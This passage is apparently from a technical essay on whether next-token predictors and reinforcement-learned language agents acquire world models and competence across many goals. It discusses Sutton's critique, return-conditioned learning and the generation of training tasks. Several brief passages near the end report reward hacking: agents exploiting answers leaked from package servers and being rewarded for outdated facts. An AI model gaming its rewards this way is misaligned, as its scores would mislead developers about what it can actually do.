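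The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than current language models use, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss. The network may also take an enormous amount of time to run. One of Cao and Vempala's examples is text of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". The writer can start from the primes and multiply them, which is easy, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Predicting text can therefore require more ability than writing it did, though that doesn't mean a network of practical size will acquire it.

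Two other limits matter more for competence. First, the guarantee applies only to openings drawn from the same source as the training text, and an agent's own commands soon produce a history that no document contains. Second, the network only has to match the text. If a third of the worked solutions in the corpus contain a mistake that a small checker can spot, about a third of the network's solutions must contain one too, or the checker could tell the network's solutions from those in the corpus.

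### What happens when the prompt asks for success

A prompt can ask for better than the average of the text, for instance by stating that the attempt worked. Suppose a forum has 100 posts about the same router fault. Ten people updated the router's software, which works 90% of the time. The other 90 switched it off and on again, which works 50% of the time. That makes 9 successes from updating and 45 from restarting. A predictor that knows only that the attempt succeeded will pick the update 9 times out of 54, or 17% of the time. Its success rate is then

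$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.5 \approx 0.57.$$

An agent that always updated would have a success rate of 0.9, so the failure rate δ is 0.33/0.9, or about 0.37. Copying the forum without mentioning success gives 0.54, so asking for success adds only three percentage points. The predictor has made no error, because most people who fixed their router did so by restarting it.

Researchers know this problem from reinforcement learning, where some have trained sequence models on records of past play, each labelled with its final score, and then asked for the actions that go with a high score. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the resulting policy as

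$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)},$$

where β is how often the people in the records chose action a in state s. The request for success multiplies each action's popularity by how well it works, so a popular action that works fairly well can beat a rare one that works very well. In one of their examples, the good action works 99% of the time but only 1% of the records contain it, and the bad action has these figures reversed. The predictor picks each half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several scores at once, so that a prompt can ask for a particular combination of them.

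The theorem on many goals tolerates a δ of 0.37, or even 0.9, if that δ holds at sufficient depth. But the losses multiply with each stage of a goal. On a goal with ten stages, each offering a choice like the router's and no second try, the best agent would complete all ten 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power) and the predictor 0.3% of the time, which is a δ of 0.99. At the fifty or so sub-goals needed for a usefully accurate world model, the predictor's success rate would be a tiny fraction of the best agent's.

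A predictor can also choose badly when the value of one choice depends on later ones. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a predictor is trained on records of players who chose at random. When told that the player won, it starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because its forecast assumes that a typical player will choose the remaining cards, and few of those players would play two more diamonds. Yet the predictor itself would always play them after a first diamond, so it wins two-thirds of its games when it could win them all by starting with a diamond.

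### How defenders of the view can reply

One reply is that much of the digital world isn't random, since a given program usually responds to a command the same way each time. If updating always fixed the router and restarting never did, every success in the records would be an update. A predictor told that the attempt succeeded would then always choose updating, even if few people had thought of it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this method of predicting actions given success is optimal when the environment is deterministic and the records include the best possible result.

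However, small amounts of randomness can spoil this. The limit on the shortfall is ε(1/α + 3)H², where ε is the chance that a step goes differently from usual, α is the share of records that reach the requested score, and H is the number of steps. For a 200-step repair that a tenth of the records complete, with a one-in-a-million chance of an unusual outcome at each step, the limit is 0.52. This worst-case limit allows for an agent that fails about half the time when success could have been nearly certain.

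The records also have to include complete successes. If typical writers get each of 50 sub-goals right half the time, all 50 will be right in about one record in 10¹⁵, and Xiaomi's larger model was trained on only 3 × 10¹³ tokens. A user can ask for the sub-goals one at a time, which helps when the early choices don't spoil the later ones. A network can also learn from partial successes if the task is regular enough. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that the method can't in general combine the good half of one record with the good half of another.

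A better reply is to ask for a high average score instead of a single success. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that a successful attempt may just have been lucky, and that more data of the same kind doesn't help. In their example, one option always gives 1, and a gamble sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A predictor given a final score of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time and loses 0.17 per game on average. They instead group the records by how people acted rather than how lucky they were, label each record with its group's average score, and ask for a high average. On the router forum, all the updates would be labeled 0.9 and all the restarts 0.5, so a predictor asked for 0.9 would always update. Their method raised the score from −0.02 to the maximum of 1 on a gambling game, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

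An ordinary prompt can do something similar by describing the author, and Andreas's argument helps explain why. Suppose each forum member always uses the same fix. If the prompt shows that a member's last ten repairs all worked, the chance that the member is an updater rises from 10% to about 98%, and a predictor that continues in that member's voice will nearly always update. This works only if the text contains people who reliably do the right thing and shows which ones they are. Describing the author would not help if every member chose the update at random one time in ten.

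Instruction tuning addresses the cause of the problem by changing how often the good action appears in the examples. If the people who write or select the responses choose the update 95% of the time, a model that copies them succeeds 88% of the time, and δ falls to 0.02. The view therefore depends on these people being able to recognise good actions, which they may not be able to do for deep or unfamiliar goals.

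Making the model favour its most probable action is less reliable. According to *Transcendence* (2024), this works like a majority vote among the experts in the training data, and the model can outperform every one of them when the majority favours the best action. On the router forum, the majority wrongly favours the restart, so the model always picks it and succeeds 50% of the time, which is worse than copying a random answer from the forum.

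Perhaps the strongest reply is that the predictor already has the information needed to choose well, and people are using it badly. If asked how a thread ends when the owner updates the software, it will forecast success 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a restart. An agent that compares the two forecasts and takes the better action has a δ of zero. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for decisions such as how much stock to order, where the decision doesn't affect the outcome being forecast. If the predictor has learned the true probabilities, choosing the best response to each forecast does at least as well on average as any single fixed action. This strategy can fail badly against an opponent who picks each move to defeat it, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the best response to a known forecast is predictable.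 The paper shows that some randomness and a very slight change to the predictor fix this, provided the predictor can take the whole history into account.

When the agent's own action matters, the forecast has to be right about what that action causes. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a trader who buys before a rise and sells before a fall, using private information that the records leave out. In the records, a profit follows every purchase and every sale. A predictor will therefore forecast a profit whether it buys or sells, but without the private information its own trades will do no better than chance. The router forum would mislead in the same way if the people who updated had first checked that old software was the cause. The doctor had the same problem with records from the old ward. The problem is less serious when people write down their reasons, as they often do in forum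 threads and textbooks.

Retraining the model on its own attempts is a remedy for both the trader and the card player. On the router forum, each round of retraining and asking for success multiplies the odds of an update by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The share of updates rises from 10% to 17% after one round and 26% after two, passes half on the fourth and reaches 98% on the tenth. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads in the limit to an optimal policy, and that a larger model or more of the same data would not. But in each round the model must act and something must record whether the action worked, so this is already a simple form of reinforcement learning.

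## The case that predicting text is not pursuing goals

Richard Sutton doubts that prompting or retraining can fix a text predictor, because he thinks prediction is the wrong basis for an agent. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he adopted the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton argues that predicting the next token isn't a goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, no action is better than any other, so there is no right thing to say and no ground truth to learn from. The network can learn only what people say, which is different from what will happen.

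Some of these steps describe pretraining, and others describe the finished model. The theorems concern only the finished model, so a fact about training matters here only if it changes how that model behaves.

### Goals and ground truth

Patel replied that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton didn't accept this as a real goal: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." His description is true of pretraining, but not of a model connected to a terminal. There, the model can output a command that deletes a folder, which changes the input it receives afterwards.

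The goal in that case comes from the user. Sutton could object that it still isn't the model's own, but a taxi driver can be good at getting people to the airport without wanting to go there. The theorems don't require the goal to be the agent's own either. They take the goal as an input and measure how often the agent achieves it.

Pretraining does have right answers, but they are facts about the text. If most people on a forum wrongly report that a restart fixed their router, a network lowers its loss by predicting that report. What the network learns from text can still help it later, when something does check its actions. So Sutton's conclusion that text can't even provide useful prior knowledge doesn't follow from his argument, which is that a prior is an initial belief about some truth and text prediction doesn't define any such truth.

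Patel notes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that, after reinforcement learning, language models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote whole working applications. He argues that they couldn't have done so from scratch. The way reinforcement learning works supports his argument, since a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails.

When Patel raised the Olympiad in the interview, Sutton answered that mathematics is different. A system can have the goal of finding a proof, and it can compute the consequences of each step, whereas in the physical world it has to learn what its actions do. Sutton thereby concedes that a language model can have a goal if it gets the right training. The remaining dispute is about domains where nobody can calculate the results of an action in advance. Software is in between, since it is often hard to predict what a command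 will do to a large program but easy to run it and see.

Sutton also cites history as a reason to distrust human data. He says that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and that methods that learn from experience then overtake them. Patel points out that AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which started from none, both became superhuman at Go, though AlphaZero was the better player. Starting from human data may therefore be worse in the long run and still produce a competent agent.

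Sutton's other main argument is based on how animals, including humans, learn. He says that nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its muscles, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people in the Arctic had to copy their elders to learn seal hunting because no one could have reasoned out all the steps. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises a different objection from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that animals don't start from scratch because evolution has already given them much of their ability. The way animals learn also doesn't settle what a different training method can produce.

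### What people would say and what will happen

Sutton also claimed that a world model would predict events, while a language model can only predict what a person would say. Patel replied that a model will predict how a user will respond if you ask it to. Sutton said that this is only an answer to a question, because the model isn't surprised when the prediction turns out wrong and doesn't change as a result.

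Patel later objected that this defines a world model by how it is supposed to be built instead of by what it can do. He is right under the definition that Richens and colleagues use, which counts any accurate approximation of the transition probabilities, however the agent acquired it. Whether a language model has a world model is therefore a question for experiments.

The contrast between speech and events is also too sharp, because developers train models on text that records events, such as terminal logs, tide tables and football results. The more serious difficulty is that somebody else chose the commands in the terminal logs, possibly for reasons the logs leave out.

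### Learning after training

By 2026, Sutton was giving more emphasis to the objection that language models don't learn while people use them, since their weights, or parameters, stay fixed. He makes this objection in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with Javed, his former student. His reason is what the two call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

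For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". A simulator contains only what people decide to put into it. Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how to do this before they could generate good data for it, while a drone that learned from experience could fly around and listen. An interviewer brought up self-driving cars, which some companies have trained mainly in simulation, and Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and keep correcting it.

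Sequoia Capital's interview is more favorable to pretraining than the one with Patel. Javed says developers can pretrain as much as they want, and that the big disagreement is about stopping there. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, but that in practice people attached to prior knowledge have neglected learning. These remarks largely undercut the earlier claim that text can't provide prior knowledge. However, the two founders think their own learning algorithms would require training a new model from scratch.

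A model with frozen weights can still satisfy the theorems, because a policy takes the whole history as an input. If an airline's site rejects a date, a booking agent can read the error message and swap the day and month in the dates it enters from then on. Patel made a similar point about models that notice halfway through a mathematics problem that their approach is wrong and start again. But a model can take in only a limited amount of history, and a new conversation usually begins without it. The big world hypothesis is therefore a reason to expect a frozen model to be competent only in environments that its training covered or that it can work out within one conversation.

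Sutton also says the field has no example of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed narrows this claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered itself. The claim is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's account of how GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games, though Sutton could fairly reply that Astra's weights did not change during the game.

### Scoring one token at a time

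Sutton's objection seems to have a mathematical counterpart. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent with only immediate goals can be optimal without a world model. Pretraining also scores predictions one step at a time, and Patel himself describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. One might conclude that a text predictor is an agent with immediate goals and therefore has no world model.

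However, an agent can have a model it doesn't need. One robot might know that the button starts the machine 30% of the time and the lever 20% of the time, while another always presses the button. If their only goal is to start the machine at the next step, they behave identically. The proof shows that nobody can tell them apart by their choices, so it gives no evidence about which one you have.

The argument also confuses how a system was trained with what it can do. A network trained to predict single tokens may still succeed at goals with fifty sub-goals, and if it does so reliably enough, the main theorem applies to it.

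A text predictor also has to give accurate probabilities, whereas an agent with immediate goals only has to rank its actions correctly. Suppose a log records many presses of the button, and the machine starts after 30% of them. A network that gives "started" a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.64 for 0.9. A world model in Richens and colleagues' sense is a table of one-step probabilities, so scoring predictions one step at a time is a good way to learn one, provided the log shows what the agent's own presses would do.

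Predicting one token can also require anticipating what comes much later in the text. A recipe lists its ingredients before its steps, so a network that predicts the word "separated" after "three eggs" has to anticipate that the cook will later whisk the whites. The network may be able to infer this from the recipe's title, but only if it has learned something about how people make soufflés. Similarly, Douglas and colleagues note that a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess. Each move it predicts may be part of a plan that produces an advantage only ten moves later.

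The training does not, however, reward the network for influencing what happens. The network has to foresee how the soufflé will turn out, but it is not rewarded for choosing an ingredient that would make the soufflé better. Sutton is right about this part of his point about goals, and the effect can show up in the finished model. The card player in the previous section avoided the winning first move because it predicted that a typical player would waste it.

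### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) set out a precise form of Sutton's distinction between what people do and what will happen four years before the interview. One of its examples is a gambling problem with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results, but nobody tells it which machine is best. It then has to play in the expert's place.

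While the expert is playing, each choice is a clue to which machine is best. The model's own first choice is no clue at all, because the model picked it at random. Ordinary prediction doesn't distinguish between the two. If θ is the best machine, *a* the choice and *o* the result, the predictor updates its probabilities by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

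Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the model's probability that machine 3 is best. Instead, the probability rises from 20% to 33%, because an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, and this outweighs the loss. After four losses in a row on machine 3, the probability reaches 80%.

The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(*a*), which means removing the middle factor:

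$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Now the probability falls to 8% after one loss and 0.3% after four. Ortega and colleagues simulated three games of twenty rounds with each formula. With the first formula, the model settled on a bad machine in two of the three games. In one of those two, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won only five rounds. With the second formula, it was playing the best machine nearly every time by the end of all three games.

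Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen in a language model. In their example, the model is asked about a research paper and guesses that the author is Maxwell. People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as if the guess were true.

The error depends on the expert knowing something that the record leaves out. According to Ortega and colleagues, it becomes negligible when the observations reveal the hidden facts. This is encouraging for training on other models' terminal sessions, because the record can include nearly everything the other model saw. Records of human engineers are riskier, since an engineer may act on unrecorded information, such as a phone call from a colleague.

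The remedy is harder to apply to a trained network than to a formula, because the network has no separate factor to remove. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model chooses an action and an expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the model's own action goes into the history. Over many games, the network learns that its own choices carry no information about which machine is best.

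This requires an expert who knows the answer and can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings of the expert aren't enough, because if the expert played machine 1 and the model chooses machine 3, the recording doesn't show what machine 3 would have paid. More recordings don't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Another approach is to retrain the model on its own attempts, as in the previous section. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. They trained a small network on the play of experts who always knew the full code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, even though it had no information about their correct settings. Retraining on its own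 attempts, including failures, cut the measured error in this prediction from 1.39 to 0.18. The network opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, up from 16%), so retraining improved its predictions much more than its play.

A network that learned only from random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time, so the expert records were very useful even though they created a false expectation. This supports Patel's view of human data as a starting point. A fairer comparison would have let the random-play network learn from its own successes.

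Full-sized language models show a related problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, even though a correct addition to a wrong total counted as correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the earlier answers were right, but they still got worse as the errors increased.

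We would expect this of a text predictor, since a page with many wrong sums is likely to contain more. The model has to infer how careful the writer is, and it treats its own apparent mistakes as evidence of carelessness. The difficulty of the task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which used the same family of models, found that a counter that only goes up by one stays accurate under conditions where the running total fails.

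The effect disappeared in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have directed the models towards getting the task right instead of continuing the text. But these models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models that didn't reason first, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the difference.

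## The case that reinforcement learning on many tasks supplies the missing breadth

Many AI developers expect that retraining can do for most computer tasks what it does for the router model. In their view, pretraining gives a model a rough idea of how to approach almost any task, practice with scores turns that idea into reliable success, and practice on enough different tasks makes the success general. Few people doubt that practice works for the tasks a model practises, but people disagree about how far the success spreads to other tasks.

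### What scored action adds to prediction

Ten rounds of retraining on its own successes raise the router model's share of updates from 10% to 98%. The effect is larger on long goals. On the ten-stage goal, a predictor asked for success had a failure rate δ of 0.99, and the same retraining lowers δ to about 0.10. On a fifty-stage goal, δ after retraining is about 0.42. If the model did that well on every fifty-stage goal, a transition probability of 0.5 could be estimated from its choices to within about 0.13.

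Practice also corrects what a model learned from misleading records. Suppose updating works on only 40% of routers in general, but the forum members who updated had first checked that their software was old. If a model tries both fixes on real routers, each round now multiplies its odds of updating by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Even if it updates 95% of the time at first, after 14 rounds it will restart more often than it updates. Its scores depend on what its own actions caused, information that the trader and the doctor lacked.

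However, a model can learn only if some of its attempts succeed. Before any retraining, a model that copies the forum would complete the ten-stage goal about once in 475 attempts. Only 3% of groups of 16 attempts would include a success, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. On the fifty-stage goal, one success would take about 24 trillion attempts.

Developers therefore match the difficulty of tasks to the model. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a program that estimates how often a model passes a task, then decides whether to make a harder version or a simpler one that leads up to the original. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept a general task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts.

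So far, the model has only practised on routers. Suppose the forum also has a section on printers, where cleaning the print head works 90% of the time and restarting works 50%. The model might have learned to fix the cause of a fault before trying a restart, which would help with printers, or it might have learned only to update routers. Both rules earn the same score on routers, so we can't tell from the score which one the model learned.

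The argument for variety is that fewer narrow rules succeed on many tasks than on a few. A booking agent that practises on three mock airline sites can memorise where the buttons are. On 3,000 sites with different layouts, learning to read the labels is much easier than memorising, and it will also work on new sites. But if all 3,000 sites put the day before the month, an agent that always types the day first will pass every test and still book the wrong day on a site that does the reverse. The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether training varies the features that will differ in later use.

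### Experience and mass production

Sutton criticizes text prediction and also proposes a replacement for it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, predict that new agents "will acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

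Silver and Sutton accept that earlier reinforcement learning produced narrow agents. These agents matched or beat people at games like Go, poker and StarCraft, which are closed problems with exact scores, but they didn't progress to open-ended problems. Training on human text then gave models breadth, but without the earlier agents' ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of agents to have both.

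To get there, they want rewards that measure consequences. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was good, while an expert who has only read the recipe is guessing. They propose that a user state a goal such as "improve my fitness" and a second network turn it into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent trained this way would be close to the goal-conditioned agent in the theorems, and its users would choose the goals.

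Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn continuously over months or years, and warn that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data "will quickly become outstripped". Developers have mostly mass-produced short tasks instead. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and put almost all its effort into generating tasks and environments. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to improvements in their scale, diversity and verifiability.

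This is good evidence that better tasks can help a lot without a new algorithm. It is weaker evidence that variety helps, because DeepSeek improved all three things together, and simply adding more similar tasks might have produced much of the gain. The scores that DeepSeek shows rising with more reinforcement learning also come from software benchmarks, which are close to what the model practised. DeepSeek partly answers the warning about fixed procedures by training the model itself to build tasks. It rewards the model for tasks that are hard and free of serious flaws, so the supply of tasks should improve along with the model.

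### What the training consists of

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives an unusually detailed count of the tasks on which a large model practised:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Environment | Source of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | A language model |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real code repositories | GitHub |
| Mathematics, logic and data problems that require running code | 5,908 | A real code notebook | Existing problems |
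| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments | A language model |

DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on this stage as on pretraining.

Software repair tasks come from bug reports on GitHub, each paired with the code change that fixed the bug. An agent installs the project, and DeepSeek keeps the task only if the known fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks no other tests. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes another method, inserting bugs into working code and writing a matching bug report for each.

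For web search, one agent picks an obscure subject, explores it and writes a question with an answer. Several other agents then try to answer it, and the question is kept only if the original answer is right and all of theirs are wrong. For the general tasks, an agent fills a database, writes tools for using it, and creates a simple task and a program that checks the answer. It then makes the task harder step by step. DeepSeek describes the resulting tasks as "hard to solve but easy to verify".

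Other collections are similar in size. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) uses 37,484 generated tasks to train a 27-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal. *SynthTools* (2025), from Columbia University and the company Oumi, offers 79,925 tasks in 6,800 environments across 100 fields.

The tools in *SynthTools* have no real software behind them, so a language model makes up the response when an agent uses one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this use of language models as simulators. It cites a study in which models trained for the purpose predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in well-structured text environments. At that rate, if the errors are independent, about 61% of fifty-step attempts would contain no error. An agent that practises in such a simulator learns how the simulator behaves, including its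 mistakes, so *SynthTools* filters out tools that the language model can't imitate reliably.

By September 2026, DeepSeek was basing many of its tasks on real use. Its employees and partners used the model in their daily work and reported failures. DeepSeek then built mock copies of the business software involved and had the model practise on similar cases. For coding tasks, some agents build the environment, others attempt the task, and another looks for errors and ways to cheat. An attempt can now reach a million tokens, and DeepSeek runs millions of these environments at once.

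### How these tasks compare with the theorems' goals

Each task gives the agent a goal, as the theorem on many goals requires. But the theorem is about many different goals in one environment, and these collections have few tasks per environment. DeepSeek's general set averages 2.4 and the *SynthTools* set has 12, whereas the proof uses about 50,000 goals for an environment with just 20 states. An agent that sees a repository once, with one failing test, can often guess the goal without reading the request. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another coding model, lists among its methods "re-tasking", which means setting new tasks in an environment that already works.

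This gap is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because the environments overlap. Many of them use the same programming languages and terminal commands, so what an agent learns in one also holds in thousands of others. Software is also fairly predictable. When an action always has a certain result, or never does, the limit on the error that Richens and colleagues prove is zero at any depth above 1. One trial of the action is then enough, so the proof needs about 2,000 goals of depth 3 instead of 50,000 goals of up to depth 51. Competence at short either-or goals could therefore reveal an exact model of a predictable environment, though it reveals very little where chance matters.

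Many of the tasks are long but not deep, because the checker tests only the end result. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* gives credit for each check that an attempt passes, so its scores reflect several sub-goals, but not necessarily a sequence of them.

Some tasks can be completed in more than one way. DeepSeek's example of a general task is planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. The agent can succeed with a hotel in any of three price bands, and which band is easiest depends on what is in the database.

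However, 14 of the 15 tools for this task only look things up, and the last one submits the answer, so the agent never changes a hotel or a price. The task requires a lot of searching through combinations but almost no knowledge of the effects of actions. Software repair tests that knowledge better because edits can change how the program behaves.

The causal theorem requires the environment to change while the objective stays the same. *IQuest-Q1* also lists "fault injection", which means deliberately breaking part of a working system. DeepSeek trains its 2026 model in several coding harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results, so the model can't rely on one set of tools. Both methods change how the environment responds, so they come closer to meeting the theorem's requirement than another thousand trips would. But Richens and Everitt assume low regret under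 every local change, while the training includes only changes that a developer or a task-writing model thought of.

### Who chooses the tasks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this dependence on human choices is a likely reason for models' uneven abilities. In November 2025, he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that nobody has to choose the data for pretraining, because the answer is "everything". Reinforcement learning requires a choice, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams that keep producing new environments. He thinks these teams "take inspiration from the evals", meaning the benchmarks, often without realising it, because they want good scores when the model is released.

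A model could look much more competent than it is if the benchmark resembles its training tasks. Suppose a fifth of users' requests resemble those tasks, and the model succeeds at 90% of them but only 40% of the rest. It will score 90% on the benchmark but succeed at only 50% of users' requests.

The size of that gap depends on how well models generalise, and Sutskever thinks they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first.

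The published task sets partly fit his description. Web search and software repair make up 88% of the tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, and both have well-known benchmarks. The benchmarks may not have guided that choice, since people also want help with searching and programming. But the choice did matter, because DeepSeek found that practice on search and code alone did not improve scores on three benchmarks of other tool use, while practice on its general tasks did.

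The obvious reply is to add more kinds of tasks and take them from real work instead of benchmarks. DeepSeek's use of reported failures is one way to do this. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes another, in which experts review real work scenarios from the semiconductor industry and a program turns them into environments. The same method also produced useful training data for game development. But the paper says that training data for scientific and industrial work remains scarce, so coverage is still far from even.

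The need for automatic checking also limits which tasks developers can choose. It is easy to check whether a trip stays within budget, but hard to check whether a research question is worth asking. This limit matters a great deal for everyday competence but less for the theorems, because a program with access to the whole environment can check any goal in the theorem on many goals. Developers could even generate thousands of the strange either-or goals from the proof.

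A score that rewards the wrong knowledge is a more serious problem for the theorems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that the difficulty of checking what agents do often limits this kind of training more than the agents' ability does. In one example, an agent searches saved copies of web pages and earns a reward for confidently finding a fact that is now out of date. Some of DeepSeek's agents found answers leaking from the servers that supply software packages. An agent that learns to look there has an accurate model of its training environment but doesn't need to understand the bug it was asked to fix.

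### Patel's change of mind

In the interview with Sutskever, Patel said developers could respond to narrow competence by continuing to add environments or by looking for a way of learning in which practice in one environment improves performance in others. A year later, Patel expects AI to do much of the research that leads to broader ability.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is the progress in mathematics, where every result can be checked. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2026, a model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions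 that each carry a million-dollar prize.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new idea makes training more efficient or models smarter, which they can measure.

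Patel (2026) doesn't think reinforcement learning already produces breadth. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 "is also narrow intelligence", because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the work of his video editor. He expects breadth to come later, once AI that is good at AI research makes as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

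Patel explains why narrow research ability would lead to general improvements by pointing out that learning methods tend to spread from one field to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation. They first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields. But a learning method can work in many fields without producing a single model that is competent in many fields. Using reinforcement learning for legal work, for example, may still require legal tasks and a way to score them.

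Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, similarly argues that most of the work is turning a vague aim into something a model can improve at without gaming the score. Patel replies that there are good measures of general progress, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. This would measure how a system learns instead of any one skill, so researchers could use it to compare learning methods without choosing tasks for every field. The test works only if the model hasn't practised on similar games, which is already hard to know for the models that do well on ARC-AGI-3.

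## Whether success on average is enough

Pretraining lowers the average loss over a body of text, and reinforcement learning raises the average score over a set of tasks. Neither limits how badly a model can do at any one goal. Richens and colleagues assume such a limit for every goal up to a certain depth. Other researchers have since tried to rely only on average-case competence, which is closer to what training produces.

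An agent can have low average regret and still fail every goal of one kind. Suppose that 1% of a booking agent's goals depend on how often the airline keeps a seat when the payment times out. An agent that fails all of those goals and handles the others perfectly has an average regret of at most 0.01. But it may respond to a timeout in the same way whether the airline keeps the seat 5% or 95% of the time, in which case we could not infer that probability from its behaviour.

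More training of the same kind may not help, because a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail. If Xiaomi's developers trained this agent, about 16 of the 1,568 tasks in each training step would involve a timeout. The agent's average success could keep rising while its success on those tasks stayed at zero.

These failures break the original guarantee, even for transitions that the agent handles perfectly. But the proof deals with one transition at a time, so an outsider could still recover those transitions.

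### Agents that fail some goals completely

Richens and colleagues raised this problem themselves and tested it on small artificial agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a record of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then took whichever bet looked better under its estimates. The researchers then tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

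The bets were simpler than the one with the bell and the lamp. For the maintenance robot, such a bet would be a choice between starting the machine some number of times in a row and failing to start it some number of times in a row. Cifuentes has since proved that two-way bets like these are enough to recover a model, provided the agent's failure rate is below 0.5 on every bet.

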